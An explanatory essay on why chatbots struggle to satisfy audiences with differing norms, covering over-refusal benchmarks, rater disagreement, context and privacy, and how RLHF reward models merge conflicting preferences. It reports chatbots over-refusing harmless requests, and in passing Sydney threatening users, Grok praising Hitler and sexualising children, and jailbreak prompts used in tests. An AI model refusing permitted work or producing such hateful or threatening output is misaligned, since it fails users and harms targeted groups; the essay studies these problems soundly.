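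A chatbot that avoids discussing race, religion or gender will most often fail the people who need to mention these subjects to describe their own lives. It may even refuse to translate a sentence because of one word in it. Kempt and colleagues therefore worry that excessive caution can marginalise minorities, even though developers often add it with them in mind.

Meta's rules were too permissive on one point. They banned hate speech but made an exception that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the exception puzzled her. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. A historian might have a use for an example of racist argument, but Meta would still be its author in a way that it isn't when a user posts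 one on Facebook.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure over-refusal, which is when chatbots refuse harmless requests. They had one language model write requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and another judge whether they were really unsafe. They kept only the requests that at least one model in a pool refused. Human annotators then picked about 1,100 that a chatbot could safely answer given enough context. The researchers tested 29 models on these requests. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, whereas DeepSeek-R1 complied with about 88%.

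Those percentages greatly overstate how often models refused people in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately collected requests that models tend to refuse. The models are also old now. The gap between them is more informative. Since they all received the same requests, it suggests that developers had considerable freedom in how cautious to make them. But DeepSeek-R1's score doesn't mean its responses were the most appropriate, since a model that answered every request would score 100%.

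### A softer way to refuse

The wording of a refusal also affects how much it annoys people. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States requests, each with a motive to imagine. For a request for classic jokes, for example, a participant might play a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or someone looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. Participants then rated a prepared reply for qualities such as helpfulness, appropriateness and how frustrating it was. The study covered 3,840 pairs of requests and replies.

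Some replies were flat refusals, such as "I can't answer that." Others gave a reason or suggested a safer topic, and some answered in full. The researchers also tried what they call partial compliance, in which the chatbot discusses the subject generally but omits anything specific enough to act on. This reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Participants liked full answers most, even when they were playing someone malicious. Ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched what the participant expected, and the motive made little difference overall.

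Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance. One likely reason is that the reward models, which score replies during RLHF, often ranked it below the other kinds of refusal. Developers could change this, and the result suggests that doing so would annoy fewer users.

However, the study defined partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't disclose that the chatbot is holding something back. Some participants may have preferred it because they didn't notice that they had been refused. That may work once, but users who notice could trust the chatbot less than one that refuses openly. The experiment couldn't test for this because it used single exchanges with prewritten replies. Meta's rules, by contrast, allowed an obvious evasion. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands, the chatbot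 could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

The participants also rated replies from the requester's perspective, and nobody rated the jokes from the perspective of the group they might be used to insult. A company that relied on such ratings would learn what pleases its users, including full answers to malicious requests. But much of the public anger at chatbots comes from people who were never in the conversation.

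### Political neutrality

Political questions are the hardest for a chatbot to answer in a way that satisfies everyone. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and the chatbot sets out the main arguments on each side. Readers who all understand the reply can still disagree about whether it was appropriate. One approves because they think a company with many millions of users shouldn't steer their votes. Another wanted a direct answer and thinks the chatbot dodged the question. A third thinks one of the two positions is indefensible and that presenting them as equals is itself a political act.

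Calling one of these replies "safe" doesn't help to choose between them because, as Kempt and colleagues point out, declining to take a stance on a controversial topic is safe, but taking one with due caution can be safe too. Google favoured the first approach for LaMDA, with a rule against opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. Kempt and colleagues think a chatbot should object to racist remarks, but people who agree with them still disagree about which remarks are racist. If a user says that the country should take fewer immigrants from poor countries, readers who hear a view on policy will find the chatbot preachy if it objects, and readers who hear prejudice will find it complicit if it doesn't.

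A company also can't easily tell whether its own chatbot is neutral. Kempt and colleagues say that RLHF trains chatbots to take a culturally specific stance, which largely resembles the customs of corporate America. Someone who works in that world may see the result as ordinary politeness, while a user elsewhere notices a point of view. For the same reason, if only conservatives or only progressives rate a chatbot's replies, their ratings can't show whether the chatbot is biased or merely disagrees with them.

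A company can avoid some complaints by sending users elsewhere. In his post about Gemini, Raghavan recommended Google Search for current events and hot-button topics. Readers can find pages there that openly take sides, but a referral won't satisfy people who came to a chatbot because they wanted an answer. Partial compliance might not work any better, since a vague reply about abortion could look like the evasion that some users complain about. Zheng and colleagues tested requests involving offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy, but they did not study political even-handedness.

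### When audiences really disagree

Two groups with the same standards can be angry at each other over a chatbot's reply because they know different things. Someone who sees the QAnon narrator's story in a screenshot may be furious until she learns that a novelist requested it for a book condemning the attack. In a true audience conflict, the two audiences would still disagree even if both knew who asked for the reply, why, and who else it might affect.

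By this standard, there was no real conflict over Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers or Meta's rules on flirting with children, but there is one over whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion. Erotica for adults is a mixed case. Some people oppose it because they expect explicit chats to cause unhealthy attachment, and they might change their minds if research found no such harm. Others would find it unacceptable regardless of the research or any further facts about the conversation.

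## The argument that one standard cannot suit every audience

People who know all the facts about a conversation can still disagree about whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion. The chatbot has a further difficulty, because it usually lacks many of those facts. Leibo and colleagues combine the two problems into an argument against writing a single standard of conduct for every situation, app and community. They make it in ordinary prose, but it has four steps:

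1. What counts as appropriate differs from one context to another.
2. A general-purpose chatbot serves many contexts, and it often cannot tell which one it is in.
3. If it cannot tell two contexts apart, it has to follow the same policy in both.
4. It will therefore offend people in some contexts, unless its developer makes it so bland that it suits nobody very well.

Leibo and colleagues call the bland version a "lowest common denominator" model, and they think current chatbots already come close to it. Whatever the user wants, the chatbot tends to talk like a company's customer service representative. They find this understandable, since the chatbot does represent a company, but they object that it has no other way of talking.

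They leave the third step unstated, but a made-up example shows how it works. Suppose 100 people send a chatbot a poem and ask, in the same words, what it thinks. Seventy want blunt criticism, which would hurt the other thirty. A chatbot that is always blunt hurts thirty people, and one that is always gentle disappoints seventy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the chatbot could also be blunt half the time, but regardless of who wants bluntness. It would then hurt fifteen people and disappoint thirty-five, so more users would be unhappy than if it were always blunt.

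If the company considers hurting a user ten times as bad as disappointing one, it should choose gentleness, even though most of these users want bluntness. The same holds whenever more than one user in eleven would take bluntness badly. Ordinary caution can therefore lead a company to make a bland chatbot even when it correctly judges what most people like.

A single reply might suit both groups, although the example assumes that none does. A good critic might praise the best line and then name the worst fault, and a chatbot could ask which kind of comment the user wants. One answer also suits everybody when someone asks for the capital of France. The argument therefore applies only when no single reply would satisfy every audience, and how often that happens depends on how much people disagree.

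### How much people disagree

Companies usually have three to five people rate a conversation, which is too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which users had tried to provoke bad replies. Raters answered 16 questions about the last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the conversation "unsafe", so a conversation could be labeled unsafe because the last reply promoted a brand.

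About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe", and the rest were "unsure". Everybody might have objected to the same third of the conversations, so these totals don't prove disagreement. Better evidence is that the in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the expert considered the conversation unsafe and most raters considered it safe. A company that follows its experts will therefore apply a stricter standard than most of these raters would.

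*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The gap is large, but there were only 23 Black and 25 White raters, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration.

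They also analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters from the United States and India, and found no clear difference by race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. The odds that an East Asian woman would rate a conversation unsafe were about half those for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. Demographic traits and the batch of conversations together accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and the batch made the largest difference, so demographics alone accounted for a smaller share. A company that built one chatbot for women and another for men would still find plenty of disagreement within each group.

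Some of this disagreement may have causes other than different standards. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere beliefs from careless rating or badly designed questions. The raters also saw only the conversation, so one may have pictured a visitor looking for a historical site and another a racist making a threat.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. In some conversations participants could talk about anything they liked, and in others they chose a subject related to their values or one that divided their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

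The models' rankings changed with the subject and the participants' location. Mistral-7B, for example, ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, while PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Participants also rated replies differently when they had asked the same question. Fourteen of them, seven religious and seven not, asked whether God exists, so a difference in subject can't explain their disagreement.

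In the US sample, participants picked the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one model to satisfy a whole population. But picking at random would give 25%, so many participants did share a favourite. People who prefer one reply also aren't necessarily offended by the others.

The participants also agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. Alignment with their values averaged only 54, and the ratings varied widely. People seem to want much the same qualities in a chatbot, but they disagree about values, including whether it should share theirs.

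### Disagreement after the context is stated

If people disagree mainly because they imagine different situations, describing the situation should make them agree more. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with requests that look harmful. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the study, each of 450 requests was paired with two contexts, one intended to make an answer safe and the other unsafe. About 21 people judged each pairing.

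Context clearly changed people's judgements. If it had made no difference, a result this strong would turn up less than once in 10,000 tries, though that figure doesn't measure the size of the change. The researchers also designed the contexts to produce opposite judgements, whereas real situations are often less clear. The experiment confirms that the same words can be acceptable in one context and unacceptable in another, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

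Learning the context can change people's judgments without bringing them into agreement. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement using ordinary questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" They invented details about the person asking, such as high blood pressure, and evaluators compared two models' replies with or without these details. The details raised agreement between human evaluators by only about three to five percentage points.

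Most of the disagreement remained, but it was about which of two replies was better. Evaluators might agree more readily about whether a reply was offensive, which the experiment didn't test. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that labelling a chatbot clearly would end complaints. Two users of a comedy app, for example, can know what it is for and still disagree about whether a joke went too far.

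Context also affects judgements of safety. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied personal advice on subjects such as money and health. Evaluators rated the same replies as less safe when they knew the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from 5 out of 7 to 3. A company that tests its chatbot on anonymous questions could therefore miss harm to the people most at risk.

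### What the user knows and the chatbot doesn't

Someone who opens a chatbot knows who they are, who made the chatbot and why they are using it. The chatbot doesn't have the same information about the user, and may not even be able to tell whether it is talking to one person or in front of a crowd. Zheng and colleagues likewise complain that technical methods for deciding when a chatbot should refuse a request have no access to the user's intent.

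Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a chatbot "simply has no context at all" beyond what the user types. That is no longer true of the main chatbots, which can save details from earlier conversations and often receive the user's approximate location. These sources supply some facts much better than others:

| What the user knows | What can supply it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Account details and saved memories | A child may be using a parent's phone |
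| Where they are | Approximate location | The name of a city doesn't distinguish a library from a casino |
| Why they are asking | The conversation so far, or a follow-up question | The user may not explain, or may lie |
| Who else will see the reply | Usually nothing | The user may decide to share it later |
| What kind of app they opened | The system prompt | "General assistant" rules out very little |

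Leibo and colleagues expect a chatbot to behave appropriately in more situations once it has information about its context, and they think developers can usually supply this in the prompt. The CASE-Bench results support them. Given the context, seven models from 2024 or earlier matched the majority of human judges on 78% to 89% of the pairings of query and context, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. However, Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in contexts that people considered safe, particularly among commercial models, so a model can still be too cautious when it has the relevant facts.

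A chatbot's memory is better at supplying lasting facts about a user than the user's present purpose. Someone who wrote comedy sketches on Monday may be writing a eulogy on Tuesday, and a chatbot that relies on Monday's conversation could make a serious mistake. It could ask instead, but it can't ask about everything, because few people would answer a long list of questions to find out whether coffee is good for them. When Malaviya and colleagues had models generate follow-up questions for queries that needed more context, the models produced more than nine per query on average.

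A single reply can sometimes cover several contexts. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much over-refusal to ambiguous wording, had language models write example replies that identify both the harmless and the harmful meaning of a request. Each reply answers the harmless meaning in full, explains the concern about the harmful one, and invites the user to clarify. This is an exception to the argument's conclusion, since the chatbot doesn't need to know which meaning the user intended. But someone with an innocent question has to read a warning about something they may never have considered.

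### What it costs to know more

Some useful context, such as the day's news, public holidays and the kind of app, involves no private data. Leibo and colleagues also list sensitive details, including the user's age, gender and race. They cite research in which posts by drag queens often received high toxicity scores, and give the example of a performer who was "so proud of this bitch". Anyone who knows how drag queens talk to each other can see that this is affectionate. A filter would need information about the speaker to classify it correctly, and a system with that information can easily learn to discriminate.

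*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* argues that safety standards may depend on a user's profile, so somebody has to collect the profile. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge when this is acceptable. Under the theory, information should move in ways that fit the setting in which a person shared it. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. *PrivaCI-Bench* uses the theory to criticise most privacy tests for language models, which check only whether information identifies a person and ignore the social context in which it moves.

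Remembering past conversations can help a chatbot judge what is appropriate, but it can also cause an inappropriate reply. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about panic attacks, then asks for help with a presentation the next day while a colleague is watching the screen. If the chatbot kindly asks whether the presentation is making them anxious, it has used accurate information to adapt to its user, but it has also raised a private matter in front of a colleague. A rule against sharing data would not have prevented this, because the company didn't give anything to an outsider.

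Leibo and colleagues suggest that separate apps could make much of the private data unnecessary, because people would sort themselves by choosing which app to use. The developer of an app for drag performers could set its norms without recording each user's identity. This would protect privacy only partly, because opening the app still reveals something about the user to its operator. But the user chooses to reveal this, and probably understands how the app will use it better than they understand a general-purpose chatbot's guesses about them.

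### Whether the default pleases nobody

Some common ways of avoiding offence displease people. Participants in the PRISM study gave lower ratings to replies with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower ratings to refusals. But these and other features, such as length and layout, together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

But when Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write their own instructions for a language model, professionalism and harmlessness were among the main themes. Leibo and colleagues are probably right that a comedian wants something livelier, but many people seem content for a chatbot to sound like a competent employee.

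The default may also suit some groups better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had models write replies without any information about the user, then used evaluators' judgements to compare how well the replies fitted different users. The replies seemed to fit people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies best. This finding is tentative because human and model evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately. If it is right, "lowest common denominator" is not quite the right description, because the default would be closer to the standard of one audience, which would be the least likely to notice the bias.

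### Two apps on one phone

Leibo and colleagues imagine a tech support app with a blue icon and a comedy-writing app with a red one. Both apps run on the same model, so a user could fix a printer or write a sketch with either. But tapping the red icon shows that the user understands what kind of conversation they are starting. If they ask the comedy app about a printer and get a silly answer, it would be fair to ask why they opened that app, whereas the same answer from the tech support app would justify a complaint.

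A user who taps the icon tells the chatbot which norms apply and comes close to consenting to them. The chatbot's memory of past conversations can replace the information but not the consent. A chatbot might correctly infer from last month's conversations that a user enjoys crude jokes, but the user hasn't agreed to receive one while fixing a printer. The icons would therefore still be useful even if chatbots guessed users' preferences perfectly.

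A person who taps the comedy app's icon gives permission only for themselves, not for anyone the app mocks by name. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that users of one app may be outraged that an app with different norms exists. The label "comedy" is crude too, since a children's entertainer and a late-night comic could both open an app marked that way. The developer could offer them separate apps, but would then have to decide when to stop dividing them.

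### Context collapse

The two icons keep audiences apart. Social media researchers use the term context collapse for the opposite case, in which one message reaches audiences that a speaker would normally address separately. A teacher can tell friends in a pub about a drunken weekend, but if she posts the story online, her pupils, their parents and the head teacher may see it too. No version suits all of them, so a careful teacher will post something dull or nothing.

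Leibo and colleagues point to social networks, which have struggled to maintain one standard for everybody. Some users responded by sharing lists of accounts to block, and others moved to networks such as Mastodon, where communities can set their own rules. But Evelyn Douek's distinction between hosting material and producing it suggests that a company has more reason to be strict with its chatbot than with its users.

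The comparison with the teacher fails for private chats. All her readers see the same post, so knowing more about them would not let her write differently for each one. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, and usually only that user reads it, so it can speak differently to a child and a comedian if it can tell them apart. With enough information about each user, a company could largely undo the collapse in private chats.

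The comparison works much better when Grok replies publicly on X, or when someone shares a screenshot of a private chat, because strangers then read a reply written for someone else. Giving the chatbot more information about the user may make things worse in these cases, since a joke that fits one person's taste and history could look bizarre to everyone else.

### Chatbots with no reputation to lose

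In *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offer a different explanation for chatbots' gaffes. They argue that people watch their words because saying something vile can make them feel ashamed and lead others to gossip about them or avoid them. A chatbot predicts how a conversation is likely to go, so it loosely conforms to norms without being bound by them. A slightly different prompt can make it imitate the trolls and conspiracy theorists in its training text.

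If Browning and LeCun are right, telling a chatbot that it works for a bank won't make it as careful as a clerk who could lose her job. Companies care about their reputations and keep correcting their chatbots, but Browning and LeCun expect companies to stay behind because there are too many ways to say the wrong thing. Sydney's behavior supports their view, since it threatened people despite its assigned role as a search assistant. Leibo and colleagues would describe this as forgetting the part it was supposed to play. They think better knowledge of the context would probably make a chatbot harder to trick out of its role.

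Browning and LeCun were writing about GPT-3, the original ChatGPT and early search chatbots, and their pessimism now looks excessive. A system can predict disapproval without fearing it, and the models in CASE-Bench predicted it fairly well. A sense of shame also wouldn't satisfy a divided audience. Even a tactful person with an excellent reputation would anger somebody by telling a million strangers their own views on abortion. Browning and LeCun explain replies that almost everyone condemns better than they explain replies that divide people.

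Browning and LeCun accept that chatbots are useful in "highly scripted situations with lots of leeway", such as running a fantasy game. This comes close to recommending narrower products, though for a different reason from Leibo and colleagues, who want the user to know which norms apply. Browning and LeCun think a script leaves fewer chances for a chatbot's careless remarks to do damage.

### A minimum that everyone shares

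Someone could accept that manners vary and still think a chatbot needs only the norms everybody shares. The company would prohibit things like cruelty and exploitation everywhere and not worry about the rest. *CASE-Bench* includes a small example of such a rule. Its dataset labels requests about child-related crimes as unsafe whatever the context, according to BriansIDP's repository. The researchers took this rule from an earlier benchmark, not from their raters' judgements.

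Leibo and colleagues reply with a distinction from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. A "thick" morality contains a culture's particular customs and meanings, while a "thin" one contains only what could bind people anywhere. They argue that a morality able to please everyone at once must be thin, if it exists at all. People also don't learn a shared core first and add their own culture's rules afterwards. They point out that even the goal of stopping AI from killing everyone causes arguments, because some people would rather spend the money on caring for the sick.

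That example shows that people rank their goals differently, not that any group wants the outcome. A company can forbid something nobody wants without settling how much anyone should spend on preventing it. A short list of such prohibitions, if enforced, would have prevented many of the worst episodes, including Grok's praise of Hitler and its sexualised images of children.

The list would be much less help with the poem. Nearly everyone agrees that a critic shouldn't be cruel, but they disagree about whether a particular blunt remark is cruel or merely honest. Whoever trains the chatbot has to decide, and will use their own culture's idea of cruelty.

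## How training merges many people's judgements into one policy

An AI company fits a reward model, the part of RLHF that scores replies, to thousands of raters' comparisons instead of ruling on each blunt remark individually. If raters disagree about where honesty becomes cruelty, the reward model still gives each reply a single score.

### From comparisons to a score

For each comparison, the company stores the message, both replies and which one the rater preferred, but usually not who the rater was or what situation they were imagining. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these missing facts hidden context. It describes an imaginary college admissions chatbot whose customers say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something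 else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

Hidden context can also come from the company's own instructions. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the less harmful one. If a developer combines the two sets, the reward model is trained without information about which instruction each rater was following.

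Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula gives A a small lead, as if everyone found it slightly better, even though 60% may have loved A and the rest found it disgusting.

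### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this method ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. The rule scores each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives, across all raters and whatever their hidden context.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score independently of the rest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the second assumption by weighting each comparison reply by how often it appears. The third fails in practice because one neural network scores every reply, so adjusting one score shifts others. The paper describes constructed cases in which every rater prefers one reply but the fitted model scores the other higher. The theorem therefore describes the method's general tendency, and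 a real chatbot may depart from it.

### A joke for two audiences

Suppose that comedy users and office users rate three replies to a request for a joke. Comedy users like the sharp joke best, then the mild joke, then a refusal. Office users like the mild joke best, then a refusal, and the sharp joke least. The data don't record which group a rater belongs to. Adding up each reply's win rates gives the same order as averaging them:

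| Reply | Who prefers it | If 60% are comedy users | If 80% are comedy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke | Comedy users, over both alternatives | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Mild joke | Office users over the sharp joke, everybody over a refusal | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |
| Refusal | Office users, over the sharp joke | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

With 60% comedy users, the mild joke wins, although most people prefer the sharp one, which would beat each alternative in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of result among the known failures of the Borda count. With 80% comedy users, the sharp joke wins and the office users get the reply they like least. If *p* is the share of comedy users, the sharp joke scores 2*p* and the mild joke scores 2 − *p*, so the winner changes at *p* = 2/3.

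The same rule can therefore make a chatbot bland or offensive, depending on who rated the replies, even if every rater answers honestly. If the company records the context and scores each group's ratings separately, the conflict disappears, because comedy users prefer the sharp joke and office users prefer the mild one. Real groups are less united than these, so some disagreement would remain within each.

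Fitting the formula to the 60% case, with the refusal's score set to 0, gives the sharp joke a score of about 1.24 and the mild joke about 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer the mild joke to the sharp one, when only 40% do. This error occurs because each response gets a single score, and the mild joke's score also has to reflect that every rater preferred it to the refusal.

The developer also chooses how hard to push the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give any of the three replies. In the standard theory, a gentle push would make it tell the mild joke 51% of the time and the sharp joke 38%. With a push ten times as strong, it would tell the mild joke about 95% of the time and almost never tell the sharp joke, which most people preferred. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing preference collapse.

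### Small choices that change the winner

The outcome also depends on how the company prepares its data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers first reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a majority verdict. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. The sharp joke then wins whenever comedy users are more than half, so at 60% the office users get the joke they dislike because of how the company processed the votes.

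Near-duplicate replies can also change the result. With 70% comedy users, the sharp joke beats the mild one by 1.4 to 1.3. If the company adds a reworded copy of the refusal, the mild joke wins by 2.3 to 2.1, although nobody has changed their mind about either joke. This could easily happen in practice, since language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy Halpern and colleagues describe is to give less weight to replies that closely resemble others, which requires someone to define resemblance.

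Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. In the 60% case, comedy users could pretend to prefer a refusal to the mild joke. The sharp joke would then score 1.2, the refusal 1.0 and the mild joke 0.8, so the comedy users would get their favourite. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who rate replies in an app might.

Honest comparisons still leave out how strongly people feel. A company that would rather disappoint users than hurt them needs to know whether the sharp joke would hurt office users or merely bore them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from such comparisons alone. The Borda count tends to give extreme feelings less weight than an average would. That is bad for the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme tastes.

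### Scoring the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of scores. One version estimates the average and spread of the scores, and another estimates the probability of each of several fixed scores. A reply that some raters love and others hate should get a wide spread, even if the company never recorded why the raters differed.

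The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF. They trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, on the harmlessness comparisons, and on both together without labels. They gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher than the safe one. They also checked how often the models agreed with human raters about which reply to a harmless message was more helpful.

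| Reward model and training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

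The cautious versions rated each reply by a score near the bottom of its range of possible scores. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher average score than the safe one, but its scores were also more spread out, so the cautious model ranked the safe reply higher.

All of the improvement came from this caution, because without it the distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Still, the method detected the mixture of instructions. In the average-and-spread version, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A developer could treat a drop like this as a warning that the records are missing something important.

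A cautious reward model would probably score the mild joke higher even if 80% of users wanted the sharp one, because the other 20% like the sharp joke least. This would protect the office users by making the chatbot blander for everyone else. The spread shows that people disagree about a reply, but it doesn't identify which of them is using the chatbot.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't establish how much raters disagree, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proves that two rough quality labels for each reply, which together sort replies into something like good, normal and bad, solve the problem. The method improved results on four datasets where raters often disagreed. However, the labels came from other reward models or from language models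 acting as judges, which may apply a single standard of their own.

### What raters disagree about

Real raters often disagree, though seldom about cases as awkward as the sharp joke. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters picked opposite winners in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside pairs where nobody felt strongly. The most common source of disagreement was length, which played a part in 38% and 44%, respectively, of the disputed pairs that the researchers analysed. Other disputes involved formatting, taste or an unclear request. Refusals mattered much more in the first dataset than in the second, and 20% of the first dataset's disputes involved a choice between two ways of refusing.

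Standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed over a pair of replies as when they agreed, even when the researchers trained the models on every individual vote. A distributional model was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher than the standard models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in a model trained on majority verdicts to distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, and it is only a hypothesis that the finding extends to reward models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites other recent work in which the mix of raters and the way their disagreements were handled changed the trained model's behaviour.

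Some disagreement between raters may not reflect any stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater who has no view will still pick a reply when the task requires a choice. A company that built separate chatbots around such answers would be serving audiences that don't exist. To check for this, the company could ask the same people again later and see whether their answers stay the same.

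### Voters or jurors

Leibo and colleagues' comparison of raters with a jury suggests that raters' own tastes may hardly count. If a company's rubric tells raters to choose the reply that would suit an office, raters who use chatbots for comedy should choose the mild joke too, even if they prefer a different one. The Borda result still applies, but raters disagree much less, and the winning reply reflects the company's product design more than a vote on the raters' own tastes.

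Companies have used both approaches. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences" (quoted in Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In work published the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement.

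Coyne thinks Anthropic treated its raters' answers as evidence about what is helpful or harmful, which it could weigh against other evidence, rather than as binding votes. To have real authority, raters would need to be a representative sample of the public, and the company would have to accept decisions it disliked. Coyne warns that a company can keep control of the rules while implying that the public chose them, which appears to shift some of the responsibility for harmful replies onto the raters.

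A rubric also leaves raters room for judgement. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that rules such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't settle which should take priority when they conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how raters use this discretion. They had GPT-4o judge which of two replies better followed each of 21 principles, then looked at pairs where at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other. Human raters had chosen the reply that no principle favoured in 28.9% of these pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and in about 14% to 20% in a second dataset, depending on what they were rating.

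This result shows that a company can't assume raters working from loose instructions will apply the principles it has in mind. It doesn't show that the HH-RLHF raters ignored their instructions, because the researchers took the principles from a separate project and the raters had never received them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some replies.

Training may also fail to pass the raters' priorities on to the chatbot. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, and these ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The two small language models trained with those reward models ranked 71% and 44% of pairs differently, slightly more than before the training. The researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between replies, so the models might show different priorities in what they write.

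Some developers now have a language model compare the replies, using principles that people have written. Coyne notes that this is cheaper than human feedback and performs about as well or better on standard tests. This method also removes most of the people whose preferences the Borda count would merge. The company usually chooses the principles, and the language model interprets them using what it learned from its training text.

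### The corporate tone

The Borda count may explain why many chatbots sound like customer service staff. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours replies with broad, moderate support over replies that some people love and others hate. A polite, slightly dull answer can therefore win even if few people like it best, and strong training then makes the chatbot give that kind of answer nearly every time.

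But the joke example shows that the Borda count doesn't always favour the dull reply. If enough raters liked sharp jokes, the same method would produce a chatbot that tells them. So the method can explain why so many companies' chatbots ended up with a similar tone only if their raters also had similar tastes.

The rubric is probably the more important cause. As Leibo and colleagues argue, a company has reason to give its chatbot rules like those for employees who represent it in public. Companies that share worries about lawsuits and bad publicity will tend to write similar rules, and raters who follow those rules will reward a corporate tone even if they find it tedious.

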